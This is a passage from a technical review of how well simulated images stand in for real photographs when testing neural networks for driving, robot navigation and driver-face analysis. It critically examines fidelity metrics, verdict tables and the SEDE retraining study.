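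The experiment used 90 pictures from KITTI, a public collection of driving photographs, and three artificial versions of each. One version used style transfer to make the photograph look like a picture from the driving simulator CARLA. The other two were new pictures generated with ControlNet, one following the photograph's edges and the other its depth. Starting from photographs kept the content of each pair the same, so the experiment tested only differences in appearance. A real simulator would also have added its own errors in the shapes of cars and roads.

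They then ran three standard object detectors on the pictures, ignored objects below a certain size as too distant to matter, and counted the disagreements. In one example, a street has six cars large enough to count. The detector misses two of them in the photograph but finds both in the artificial version, which makes two missed failures. It also finds a third car in the photograph but misses it in the artificial version, which is a false alarm. The pair adds three disagreements to the count.

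The filter had three settings (contrast, brightness and sharpness), each with five values from 0.8 to 1.2, so there were 125 combinations. The table gives the number of disagreements over all 90 pairs for the best and the worst combination.

| Artificial pictures | FCOS detector | Faster R-CNN detector | SSD300 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA style | 105 to 123 | 215 to 244 | 105 to 130 |
| ControlNet, edges | 216 to 231 | 475 to 512 | 107 to 117 |
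| ControlNet, depth | 230 to 240 | 592 to 610 | 240 to 256 |

The best combination had between 3% and 19% fewer disagreements than the worst. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a stronger correlation between safety-critical errors in synthetic and real pictures, but they report counts of disagreements and no correlation coefficient. The value 1.0 leaves a picture unchanged, so the 125 combinations include the unfiltered pictures, and tuning improved on them by at most the difference between the best and worst combinations. The researchers don't report the actual improvement. They also chose the best combination on the same 90 pairs they used to score it, so some of the gain may be luck. They left a test on separate pictures for later work.

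The generator mattered more than the filter for two of the detectors. With FCOS, the CARLA-style pictures produced about half as many disagreements as either ControlNet version, whatever the filter. With SSD300, the CARLA-style and edge-based pictures performed almost equally, and the edge-based ones were better with poor filter settings. The best filter also depended on the detector. For the CARLA-style pictures, agreement was best for FCOS with contrast and brightness both raised to 1.2, and for SSD300 with contrast lowered to 0.8 and brightness to 0.9.

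Another limitation is that the count gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight. A filter that removed ten false alarms but caused five missed failures would lower the count by five, even though many safety engineers would consider the result worse.

A fourth set of pictures showed how much these measurements depend on configurability. The researchers had ChatGPT describe each photograph and DALL-E 3, a text-to-image generator, draw the description. They could not precisely control how many cars appeared or where, so even a perfect detector would have given different answers for the photograph and the drawing. They had to compare the share of nearby objects the detector missed in each image, which does not show whether it missed the same ones.

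### Distances between sets of pictures

Matched pairs are often unavailable, particularly for faces, so many researchers compare a whole set of simulated pictures with a set of real ones. The best-known measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network called Inception, trained to classify general photographs, turns each picture into a list of about 2,000 numbers. The program then calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these lists for the real and the simulated set, and combines them as

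FID = ‖μ<sub>real</sub> − μ<sub>sim</sub>‖² + Tr( Σ<sub>real</sub> + Σ<sub>sim</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>real</sub> Σ<sub>sim</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup> )

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Identical sets score zero, and a higher score means a greater difference. The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the lists without reducing them to a mean and a covariance. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies the FID formula to video clips.

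Unlike the one-sided definitions of Cheng and colleagues, FID also penalises a simulator whose pictures vary far less than real ones.

However, FID can miss rare flaws, which matter a great deal in search-based testing. Take a single feature with a standard deviation of 1. If every simulated picture is off by three standard deviations, the formula gives a distance of 9, but if only one picture in 100 is off by that much, it gives about 0.003. A tester relying on FID would regard the second simulator as almost perfect. Yet if those rare pictures contain an artefact that makes the network fail, a search for large errors will concentrate on them, and most of the failures it returns could be false alarms.

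FID also depends on Inception's features, while the tester is interested in a different network. Two sets of faces may differ in a way that barely changes Inception's features but moves every facial point. They may also differ in the background, which raises the FID but might not affect the points at all.

### Comparing matched pictures and their scores

When matched pairs exist, a tester can compare the pictures directly. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared difference between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the activations that the two pictures produce in a network trained on general images. PSNR and SSIM measure input-value fidelity. LPIPS resembles latent-feature fidelity, but again uses a different network from the one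 under test. None of the three measures whether the network under test gives the same answer for both pictures.

Testing whether better image scores go with better agreement in testing requires running the same system on real images, simulated images and simulated images that a learned model has made more realistic, then comparing its behaviour with the scores. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues list one study that compares driving behaviour across these three kinds of input, *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, by Lambertenghi and Stocco. Such comparisons are not routine, and of the 24 studies in the review that compared image quality or image features, eight used no other form of evaluation. The review warns that better image quality can leave a driving system's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change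 the test verdict if the car was braking just in time.

A more direct approach is to run the network on both pictures in each pair and calculate the correlation between its errors on the simulated pictures and its errors on the real ones. A high correlation means that pictures that are harder in simulation also tend to be harder in reality, but the errors can still differ in size. Suppose a network's errors on four simulated faces are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of the size of the face, and its errors on the matching real faces are 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. The correlation is 1, but if an error above 5% counts as a failure, as it does at IEE, two of the real faces fail and none of the simulated ones do.

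The correlation is still useful because it shows the tester could correct the problem. Lowering the limit in simulation from 5% to 2% would make all four verdicts agree. Real data never follow such a neat relationship, and a lower limit causes more false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider stricter limits reasonable when missed failures have serious consequences, provided the tester also reports the additional false alarms.

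### Comparing verdicts: a robot on a track

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) compares verdicts from tests of the LeoRover, a small wheeled robot whose neural network steers it along a taped track using pictures from a front camera. A search looked for patches of noise to add to the camera picture, favouring those that changed the steering a lot while altering few pixels. Each test had up to ten round patches covering less than 10% of the pixels.

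The search produced 600 such tests, which the researchers ran in Gazebo, a robot simulator. They chose 60 to repeat on the physical robot, 30 in which the simulated robot had left the track (ten early, ten later and ten later still) and 30 in which it had stayed on. They ran each of the 60 once there and compared the result with two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Physical robot left the track | Physical robot stayed on |
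|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The three runs at the top right are false alarms, and the 28 at the bottom left are missed failures. Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happened in reality:

58 / (58 + 3) = 0.9508

Recall is the share of real failures that also appeared in simulation:

58 / (58 + 28) = 0.6744

If the physical robot leaves the track, there is about a one-in-three chance that the simulation showed nothing wrong. Precision does not measure this because its formula leaves out missed failures. With 500 missed failures instead of 28, precision would still be 0.9508, but recall would drop to 0.10.

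The table also shows that a pass in simulation did not reliably predict a physical pass in this experiment. The simulated robot stayed on the track in 59 runs, but the physical robot did not in 28 of them (47%). An engineer could rely on the simulator to find tests that the real robot would probably fail, but not to show that it would pass the others. Sohail and colleagues conclude the same and recommend simulation for screening, followed by physical tests.

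Recall depends on how the tests were chosen, so it is hard to carry over to another project. The researchers deliberately took half their sample from tests that failed in simulation. In the median run of their search, 70% of the tests failed in simulation. If 95% of simulated failures were still real and 47% of simulated passes were still wrong, recall with that mix would be 0.82. With a milder set of tests, of which only 10% failed in simulation, recall would be 0.18, even though the simulator's fidelity would be the same. The F1 score, which was 0.789 in this study, has the same problem, and it also weights missed failures and false alarms equally.

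The 28 missed failures cannot all be attributed to unrealistic simulation. The simulated track was a large oval, while the researchers made the physical one U-shaped, with tighter turns, to test whether the results would hold on a different layout. They attribute the physical robot's earlier failures to these turns, which leave less room to recover. The turns could also explain why some tests failed only on the physical track. The researchers also defined failure differently in the two settings. In simulation, the robot failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road. On the physical track, it failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the line was out of the camera's view.

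Chance also contributes. The simulated robot left the track in 61 of the 120 runs. Each test had two simulated runs, so the odd total means at least one test gave different verdicts in its two runs. The researchers ran each test only once on the physical robot, so nobody knows how often its verdict would have changed. More simulated runs would have reduced the effect of chance, but as Lambertenghi and colleagues note, repetition doesn't correct errors built into the simulator.

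Sohail and colleagues also compared how long the robot took to leave the track in 27 tests that failed both in simulation and in reality. The correlation was 0.617, so the simulated time accounts for about 38% of the variation in the physical time. They report a *p*-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, but this correlation would need about 58 independent pairs to produce that value. With 27 pairs, the *p*-value would be about 0.0006, which still makes a chance result unlikely. The correlation excludes every physical failure that the simulator missed, so a simulator could score well and still miss most real failures.

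Because physical tests are expensive, some researchers compare several simulators instead. If the simulators agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one of them, but it may still not be real, since they may share the same wrong assumption about light, noise or friction. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask for an independent real-world reference.

### Stored pictures and closed loops

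Even perfectly realistic pictures can give the wrong verdict if the tester shows them to the network one at a time. In offline testing, the network processes a fixed set of pictures and the tester measures the error on each. In online or closed-loop testing, the network controls a vehicle, and each decision changes what the camera records next. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two for automated cars in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*

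The experiments used three public networks that turn camera pictures into steering angles, and a commercial driving simulator called PreScan. Each scenario specified 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and car speed. Offline testing measured the average difference between the network's steering angle and the correct one. In online testing, the network steered the simulated car, and the test checked whether the car violated a safety requirement. The experiments covered more than 700 scenarios and took about 350 hours of simulation.

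Every large offline error corresponded to a severe safety violation online, so offline testing raised few false alarms. But it missed many of the violations that online testing found, because small errors can accumulate. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and pointing one degree off course drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second, so it may leave its lane within a few seconds even though the error in each picture is small.

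Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the less demanding offline test would be enough. They found none in which offline and online tests agreed with a probability above 71%, and concluded that offline results could not reduce the number of online tests needed in practice.

The robot study suggests that an offline error does not always lead to a failure either. The search chose its noise patches by their effect on the steering for 51 stored pictures. In the median run, the simulated robot stayed on the track in 30% of the chosen tests. This is consistent with the finding about large errors, because the search also kept small patches with only a modest effect on the steering.

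Ul Haq and colleagues ran both halves of their comparison in simulation, so it measures the effect of the closed loop separately from that of realism. They also tested whether simulated images could replace real ones in offline tests, and concluded that they could for these steering networks. But the real recordings contained only sunny weather, so this second comparison could not show whether the simulator's rain and snow were realistic enough.

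A network that marks points on a driver's face does not steer the car, so its errors do not change the next picture in this way. The timing of those errors can still matter to the system that uses its output. If a car warns the driver only when the eyes stay closed for several pictures in a row, one misplaced eyelid may do no harm, but a run of small errors could suppress the warning. Measuring the error on each picture separately does not show either effect.

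### What driving researchers measure

The review of 235 driving studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows which of these measurements researchers use. They selected the studies from 4,195 publications, keeping peer-reviewed work from 2018 onwards that tried to measure or reduce the reality gap in testing. Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap, and 76 of those also measured it. The remaining 56 studies only measured it.

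Researchers most often report how similar the sensor data are or how well a perception system performs on them (107 studies), followed by how the vehicle drives (96). Fewer report vehicle dynamics such as acceleration (37) or safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only eight give a pass or fail rate or count how often a human had to take over, while 18 use FID, KID or FVD. The most common measurements therefore do not directly show whether a system passes, which is what a tester needs to know.

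To show that a flaw in a simulator matters, a researcher has to show that it changes the system's behaviour and that this change alters the verdict. This takes measurements of more than one type. Of the 61 studies that have them, nine cover at least three of the four types and three cover all four. The data from Lambertenghi and colleagues do not show how many of the 61 traced a flaw from the picture to the verdict.

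Of the 103 studies that tried to reduce the gap without also measuring it, 15 contain no substantive evaluation. Others show an improvement over the original simulator, but this does not establish that the remaining gap is small enough for testing. The results are also hard to check, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material. These numbers describe published academic work, and car makers may have better unpublished evidence.

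Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to publish matched simulated and physical runs with the full table of verdicts, and to separate routine situations from those close to the pass/fail limit. This separation matters because the choice of situations can make almost any simulator look good or bad. If the limit is 5%, a facial-point error of 4.9% in simulation and 5.1% in reality counts as a missed failure, even though the simulator was nearly exact. If most of the test faces are easy, the network will pass with both the simulated and the real versions, and even a poor simulator will agree with reality almost every time.

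## Two face simulators compared on the same task

Fahmy and colleagues took real photographs on which a network had failed and searched a simulator for pictures that make the network fail in the same way. Testers usually work in the opposite direction, starting with a failure in simulation and then checking whether it is real. The study used both IEE-Faces and IEE-Humans, and it is the best-known comparison of a simple face simulator with a more realistic one.

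The SEDE method ("Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs") turns each group of similar real failures into a rule about simulator settings. It then renders new pictures that follow the rule and retrains the network on them.

### The simulators and the networks

| | IEE-Faces | IEE-Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 | 23 |
| Time per picture | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Camera | Position and direction (6) | Height only (1) |
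| Lamp | Position (3) | Position, direction and colour (9) |
| Head angles | 3 | 3 |
| Person | Choice of ready-made head (1) | Age, gender, five eye settings, three skin settings (10) |
| Facial landmarks | Yes | No |

Fahmy and colleagues call IEE-Humans more realistic because its pictures contain more detail. They did not measure how closely either simulator's pictures resemble photographs. Eight of IEE-Humans' ten settings for the person affect only the eyes or skin.

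The researchers tested three networks. Two sort pictures into nine head poses, such as "turned left" or "looking up". One of these learned from IEE-Faces pictures and the other from IEE-Humans pictures. The third marks 27 facial points, so it could only use IEE-Faces. It fails on a picture if its average error is four pixels or more.

After training each network on simulated pictures, the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a mixture of simulated pictures and photographs. The table shows these mixtures and the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks.

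| | Pose, IEE-Faces | Pose, IEE-Humans | Landmarks, IEE-Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pictures in fine-tuning | 21,500 | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Photographs in fine-tuning | 476 | 476 | 6,000 |
| Accuracy on simulated test pictures | 87.10% | 85.23% | 43.22% |
| Accuracy on real test photographs | 51.65% | 51.03% | 80.06% |

Both pose networks did about 35 points worse on photographs than on simulated pictures. At this stage, the more realistic simulator had not produced a better network for real faces than the simpler one.

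The landmark network did 37 points better on photographs than in simulation. This may be partly because two thirds of its fine-tuning pictures were real, compared with about 2% for the pose networks. The simulated test may also have been unusually hard. In an earlier study, a similar landmark network scored 44.99% on a simulated head that was not in its training data (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020, *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*). A network can therefore score low in simulation and still perform well on real faces.

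### Grouping real failures by their likely cause

SEDE begins with HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), the method from that earlier study. HUDD groups failing pictures into root-cause clusters by the similarity of the network's internal activity, on the assumption that similar activity means a shared cause.

For each failing picture, HUDD calculates how much every unit in the network contributed to the wrong answer. It starts with the output and passes this "relevance" back one layer at a time:

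*R*ᵢ = Σₖ ( *z*ᵢₖ / Σⱼ *z*ⱼₖ ) *R*ₖ

Here *R*ₖ is the relevance of unit *k* in the higher layer, and *z*ᵢₖ is the contribution that unit *i* in the layer below made to it. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. The relevance values for a whole layer form a table called a heatmap.

HUDD measures the distance between two pictures by subtracting their heatmaps, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. It starts with each picture in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the variation within clusters. It picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting brings little improvement. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the most compact clusters. Inner layers are useful because they tend to filter out irrelevant details such as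 the background.

This produced 10 clusters for the IEE-Faces pose network, 11 for the IEE-Humans pose network and 10 for the landmark network.

Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to simulated pictures, for which they knew every setting, to check whether its clusters of failures correspond to causes. They counted a cluster as explained if at least one parameter varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failures, and that parameter's average in the cluster was close to a value known to be difficult. By this standard, they explained 15 of 17 clusters for a head-pose network, 13 of 15 for a gaze network and 8 of 14 for a network that detects closed eyes.

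Some of the remaining clusters had causes that no parameter controlled. The two unexplained head-pose clusters showed people with visible white teeth, which the training pictures lacked. Several closed-eye clusters showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, a feature the simulator produced but the tester could not set. HUDD can group such failures because it doesn't use the parameters, but SEDE cannot generate a rule about teeth if the simulator has no setting for them.

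The clusters can also be imprecise. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* that only a small share of the units in a layer may matter for a given error, but the distance adds up the differences for all of them. One layer in the HUDD study had 43,264 values per picture. Suppose 100 relevant values differ by 0.1 and all the others differ by 0.005. The relevant values then contribute 1 to the sum of squares and the irrelevant ones about 1.08, which is more than half of the total. Attaoui and colleagues instead cluster pictures by features from a separate, general-purpose network. The same research group later compared 99 versions of the two approaches in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023). HUDD's clusters are one of many ways to divide the failures,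 and a different division could have changed the comparison between the simulators.

### From a cluster of photographs to a rule

SEDE describes each cluster by its medoid, the photograph with the smallest average distance to the others, and its radius, the distance from the medoid to the farthest photograph. A simulated picture *i* belongs to the cluster if

distance(*i*, medoid) / radius ≤ 1

where the distance again compares heatmaps. A simulated face can therefore belong to a cluster without looking like any of its photographs, provided that the network processes it similarly. This is close to what Cheng and colleagues call latent-feature fidelity.

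For each cluster, SEDE then goes through five steps.

1. **Represent the cluster.** A search tries to find 25 simulated pictures that belong to the cluster. Once they do, it tries to make their settings as different from one another as possible.
2. **Find failures.** For each of these pictures, a second search looks for one with similar settings that belongs to the cluster and makes the network fail.
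3. **Find passing neighbours.** For each failing picture, a third search looks for a picture with similar settings that the network gets right. This picture may lie outside the cluster.
4. **Learn the rule.** A program called PART compares the settings of the failing and passing pictures and writes rules that separate them.
5. **Retrain.** The simulator renders 50 new pictures that follow the rule, and the network trains on these together with older pictures.

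The variety in step 1 keeps accidental similarities out of the rule. If the search produced only blue-eyed people with their heads turned by 45 degrees, the rule might wrongly link the failures to blue eyes. (As printed, the formula for variety rewards similar settings, because it treats the cosine similarity of two lists as a distance. The reported results make sense only if the program rewarded dissimilar settings.) PART uses the passing neighbours in step 3 to locate the boundary between success and failure.

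Fahmy and colleagues give this example of PART's output for a head-pose network. The program reads the lines from the top and applies the first one that fits.

| Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Head turned by more than 50.34° | Failure |
| Head turned by less than 13.34° | Correct |
| Head tilted by more than 60° and turned by more than 30° | Failure |
| Head tilted by 60° or less | Correct |
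| Anything else | Failure |

The third line is unnecessary, since the last line would predict failure for the same pictures. The list therefore predicts that the network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60.

PART leaves out any parameter that is the same for failing pictures and their passing neighbours. In the example, everyone in both groups is looking up by more than 10 degrees. That may be essential to the failure, so SEDE adds it to the rule. SEDE does the same for every other parameter PART left out, limiting each one to its range among the failing pictures.

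These added limits make the rules narrower when a simulator has more parameters. Suppose 25 failing pictures have values drawn uniformly and independently from the range of each irrelevant parameter. The lowest and highest values span on average 24/26, or 92%, of that range. With ten irrelevant parameters, the rule covers about 45% of the region it should, and with 20, about 20%. Extra parameters can thus let SEDE describe more causes, but they also make it more likely to leave out dangerous conditions unless the search produces more failing pictures.

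The researchers rendered 500 new pictures to test each rule. The table compares accuracy on these pictures with accuracy on random simulated pictures. The averages are calculated from the results for the individual rules.

| | Pose, IEE-Faces | Pose, IEE-Humans | Landmarks, IEE-Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tested | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Random pictures | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Pictures that follow a rule, lowest to highest | 6.2% to 79.8% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 2.0% to 39.2% |
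| Average over the rules | 50.0% | 49.2% | 26.0% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, the networks were significantly less accurate on pictures that fit the rule than on random pictures. All of these pictures were simulated, and the experiment did not test whether photographs that fit a rule, such as those of real people with their heads turned by more than 50 degrees, also produce more errors than other photographs.

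### How many real failures each simulator could match

SEDE's first search checks whether the simulator can match a cluster of real failures. A cluster without a match may be a missed failure. The definitions of Cheng and colleagues work in the other direction, from a simulated picture to a real match.

With IEE-Faces, the search found at least one matching picture for 7 of the 10 head-pose clusters. With IEE-Humans, it did so for all 11. If we treat the clusters as independent trials, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. The searches ran for 40 hours with IEE-Faces and 200 hours with IEE-Humans, because IEE-Humans renders more slowly. The next table shows the average share of clusters matched with each simulator after equal search times.

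| Time | Pose, IEE-Faces | Pose, IEE-Humans | Landmarks, IEE-Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 30% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| 15 hours | 60% | 91% | 90% |
| 20 hours | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| 25 hours | 70% | 100% | 90% |

IEE-Humans was well ahead after five hours, even though it could have rendered at most 180 pictures in that time, compared with 900 for IEE-Faces. Including the searches for failures and passing neighbours, however, the average time was 400 hours with IEE-Humans and 80 with IEE-Faces. SEDE runs these searches separately for each cluster.

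IEE-Humans matched a larger share of head-pose clusters than IEE-Faces regardless of the search algorithm. One alternative algorithm matched 4 of 10 clusters with IEE-Faces and 10 of 11 with IEE-Humans, and another matched 6 of 10 and 11 of 11. But with IEE-Faces, the best algorithm matched almost twice as many clusters as the worst, so an unmatched cluster does not prove that the simulator cannot produce a match.

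Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the unmatched clusters are due to the limited control that IEE-Faces offers. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because the search matched 9 of the landmark network's 10 clusters within five hours using the same simulator and the same 13 parameters.

The distances suggest that some clusters were easier to reach. For the IEE-Faces pose network, the pictures found by the search were on average 81% closer to the medoid than random failing pictures from the simulator. The figure was 55% for the IEE-Humans pose network and 25% for the landmark network. The search therefore had to improve most on random pictures for the network where it matched the fewest clusters in the first five hours. This could mean that failures in IEE-Faces pictures differ more from real ones, but it could also reflect how each network's clusters formed. For example, a single unusual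 photograph increases a cluster's radius, which makes the cluster easier to match.

A match also doesn't guarantee that the simulator can reproduce the failure. For one cluster, the search found pictures that the network processed similarly, but none that made it fail. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the cause was jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. They don't name the network, but the cluster counts imply that it was the IEE-Humans pose network, which had 11 matched clusters but only 10 retained. If jewellery was the cause, the simulator's realistic skin and ten settings for the person could not make up for its absence. SEDE found failing pictures for 10 of the 11 IEE-Humans clusters and 7 of the 10 IEE-Faces clusters, a smaller difference than for matches.

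More recent face renderers have similar omissions. *Registration-Free Learnable Multi-View Capture of Faces in Dense Semantic Correspondence* (2026) describes one that omits facial hair and glasses, and warns that the network trained on its pictures may do worse on people who have them. The paper treats this as acceptable because people filmed in the studio usually have neither, but a car maker could not assume the same of drivers.

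### Accuracy after retraining

Fahmy and colleagues then retrained each network on simulated pictures chosen in three ways. The random method used randomly drawn settings, HUDD chose the random pictures closest to the real failure clusters, and SEDE rendered pictures that followed its rules. All three methods added the same number of pictures for each network. The retraining also used all the photographs from the first fine-tuning and 5% of the simulated pictures. The table shows average accuracy on real test photographs, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

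| Network | Before | Random pictures | HUDD pictures | SEDE pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, IEE-Faces | 51.65% | 44.33% (−7.32) | 45.80% (−5.85) | 56.15% (+4.50) |
| Pose, IEE-Humans | 51.03% | 55.57% (+4.54) | 60.65% (+9.62) | 69.68% (+18.65) |
| Landmarks, IEE-Faces | 80.06% | 77.41% (−2.65) | 79.94% (−0.11) | 86.14% (+6.07) |

With IEE-Faces, random and HUDD pictures made both networks worse on photographs, and only SEDE pictures helped. With IEE-Humans, all three methods helped.

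For the pose networks, how the pictures were selected made about as much difference as which simulator was used. SEDE beat random selection by 11.8 points with IEE-Faces and 14.1 points with IEE-Humans. With the same selection method, the IEE-Humans network gained 11.9 to 15.5 points more than the IEE-Faces network. SEDE's lead over HUDD was slightly larger with the simpler simulator (10.35 points compared with 9.03), so the benefit of careful selection did not depend on using the more realistic one.

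HUDD had looked much better in the earlier study by Fahmy and colleagues, where it raised a head-pose network's accuracy on simulated pictures by 24.06 points, from 44.07% to 68.13%. But the new training pictures showed two head models the network had not seen before, and a random selection of them raised accuracy by 22.23 points, so HUDD's choice of pictures contributed little. The two studies used different networks, but together they show why a large gain in simulation is weak evidence of a gain on real faces.

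Fahmy and colleagues attribute the poor results with IEE-Faces to its lack of realism. In their view, less realistic pictures are less likely to contain the conditions that make the network fail, so random and HUDD selection add mostly easy pictures. Their data do not support this explanation well. The pose networks failed on 13% of random IEE-Faces pictures and 15% of random IEE-Humans pictures, and on about half of the pictures from each simulator that followed SEDE's rules. Because IEE-Faces produced plenty of failures, realism could explain the poor results only if it affected whether those failures resembled real ones or how useful the pictures were for training.

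### Why the experiment cannot separate realism from configurability

IEE-Humans was more realistic than the other simulator and also offered more parameters. These two differences are confounded, meaning that their effects cannot be told apart. The larger gain could have come from more detailed skin, from a lamp with adjustable direction and colour, from people whose age can vary, or from all of these together. Fahmy and colleagues point to realism when they discuss retraining and to the number of parameters when they discuss unmatched clusters.

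Veins, freckles and skin oil probably don't explain the failures, since they should matter little to a network that only classifies which way a head is turned. The lamp is a more plausible cause because it can cast shadows that hide half the face. In most clusters, several parameters varied much less than they did among random pictures, but the study does not list them, so we cannot tell whether the settings that only IEE-Humans offers contributed to the failures.

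Other things changed along with the simulator:

- **The networks differed.** The IEE-Faces network went through its fine-tuning pictures 9 times and the IEE-Humans network 28 times, and the two had learned from different numbers of simulated pictures.
- **The failures differed.** HUDD grouped each network's own failures, so the 10 clusters for one network are not a subset of the 11 for the other. One set may have been easier to match and correct.
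- **The amount of new training material differed.** SEDE added 50 pictures per retained cluster, which gave 350 for IEE-Faces and 500 for IEE-Humans. The IEE-Humans network therefore received 43% more new pictures.

The researchers also had no control in which they retrained the networks without new pictures. Retraining dropped 95% of the simulated pictures from the earlier mixture, which raised the share of photographs from about 2% to 25% for both pose networks. This alone could have changed accuracy. It affected all three methods equally, so it does not explain SEDE's lead, but it makes the gains and losses relative to the original networks harder to interpret.

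The test photographs are also a weakness, because all of the roughly 500 used for the pose networks show the same person. A gain of 18.65 points therefore means that the network got about 90 more pictures of that person right. Many of the pictures are nearly alike, since they come from a recording of someone turning their head. The low *p*-values (0.0004 or less) show that SEDE's lead over the other methods was consistent across repeated training runs, but not that it would hold for other drivers. The landmark network had a separate set of 1,000 test photographs from IEE, so its smaller gain of 6.07 points is useful supporting evidence for SEDE. That gain cannot be used to compare the simulators, because IEE-Humans has no landmark results.

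The researchers also used the same test photographs to find the failures from which SEDE learned its rules, to choose the best of three retrained networks, and to calculate the final score. If results are normally distributed, choosing the best of three runs raises the expected result by about 0.85 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of two points, this would add about 1.7 points of accuracy without any real improvement. HUDD, SEDE and random selection all had this advantage over the original networks. HUDD and SEDE, unlike random selection, also used the test failures to choose training pictures. A fair estimate would need photographs of people whose pictures were not used to find the failures or choose the network.

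IEE's tools would allow a better comparison. Engineers could fix the ten settings for the person in IEE-Humans, which would reduce the configurability but keep the realism. They could also keep all 23 parameters and reduce the realism instead, by rendering simpler skin and hair. Both tests would use the same network and real failures as before. If accuracy fell much more in one test than in the other, it would be clearer which property had mattered.

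### Comparisons from driving research

*SimScale* (2025), a driving study, varied realism while changing fewer other things. It trains planners, networks that choose a car's path, partly on simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The study split the simulated data at a PSNR (the pixel-based measure of similarity) of 27. For one planner and one training method, the higher-PSNR data gave a score of 41.3 in the first round of simulation, compared with 40.8 for the lower-PSNR data. In the second round, the scores were 42.9 and 41.6. The study concludes that better visual fidelity makes simulated data more useful.

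The gains of 0.5 and 1.3 points are much smaller than the 12 to 15 points that separated the two pose networks, although the scales are not comparable. *SimScale* measured realism, which Fahmy and colleagues did not, and used one simulation method throughout. But scenes that are hard to reconstruct may also differ in traffic or layout, so the split may not fully isolate realism.

*SimFusion* (2026) compares driving simulators by the number of failures they reveal. Its method learns when a test needs a high-fidelity simulator and when a low-fidelity one is enough. Across three case studies, the method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as testing only in the high-fidelity simulator. An additional experiment indicated that this improvement came from choosing the right simulator for each test, not merely from having two. In the face study, IEE-Humans matched more clusters than IEE-Faces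 even when both had the same number of hours, but dividing the time between them was not tested.

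## When retraining on simulated images helps on real ones

When a tester finds simulated images that a network gets wrong, the obvious fix is to add them to the training set with the correct labels and continue training. The network then usually does better on similar simulated images. Any improvement on real photographs depends on whether the network learned the condition it had missed, the look of the renderer, or how the renderer places labels.

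### What a network learns from a simulated failure

Suppose a network misplaces the mouth when a shadow falls across it, so an engineer renders 500 such faces and retrains the network on them. Training adjusts the network in whatever way reduces its error on those pictures. It may learn to find a mouth in shadow, as the engineer intends. But the pictures also share very smooth skin and noise-free shadows, so it may learn a shortcut that works only on rendered skin. If the renderer places the corner of the mouth slightly further in than human annotators do, the network will learn that offset too. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar problem in robotics, where a control program can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors.

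The error on simulated pictures falls in all three cases. To tell them apart, the tester needs photographs with and without the shadow.

| What the network learned | Photographs with the shadow | Photographs without it |
|---|---|---|
| The missing condition | Error falls | Little change |
| The look of the renderer | Little change, or error rises | Little change, or error rises |
| The renderer's labelling habits | Points shift in a consistent direction | Points shift in the same direction |

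The average distance from the human labels can rise by the same amount in the last two cases, so the tester also has to check the direction of the errors. Real results will often be a mixture of these cases.

A gain on photographs doesn't prove that the network learned the missing condition either. *Procedural Generation of Videos to Train Deep Action Recognition Networks* (2016) used 39,982 rendered clips of 35 human actions to supplement scarce real videos, and reports significant gains on real actions that differed from the simulated ones. The network must have learned something more general from the rendered clips. In the shadow example, the engineer should therefore check whether the error decreases more on photographs with the shadow than on those without it.

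### Training on rendered faces alone

Most of the evidence about faces comes from training new networks rather than repairing failures in existing ones. In the best-known example, from 2021, Wood and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 rendered faces and tested them on photographs. Their renderer drew on scans of 511 people, 27,000 expressions, 448 lighting environments and a wardrobe that included 36 pieces of headwear and 11 of eyewear. They estimated the rendering cost at $7,200.

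They used the same pictures for landmark localisation, which means finding 68 points on the face, and for face parsing, which means assigning every pixel to a class such as skin, nose or upper lip. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the photographs supplied with each benchmark.

| Test | Trained on photographs | Trained on rendered faces |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, Helen (F1 score, higher is better) | 91.6 | 92.0 |
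| Parsing, LaPa (F1 score, higher is better) | 90.9 | 90.1 |
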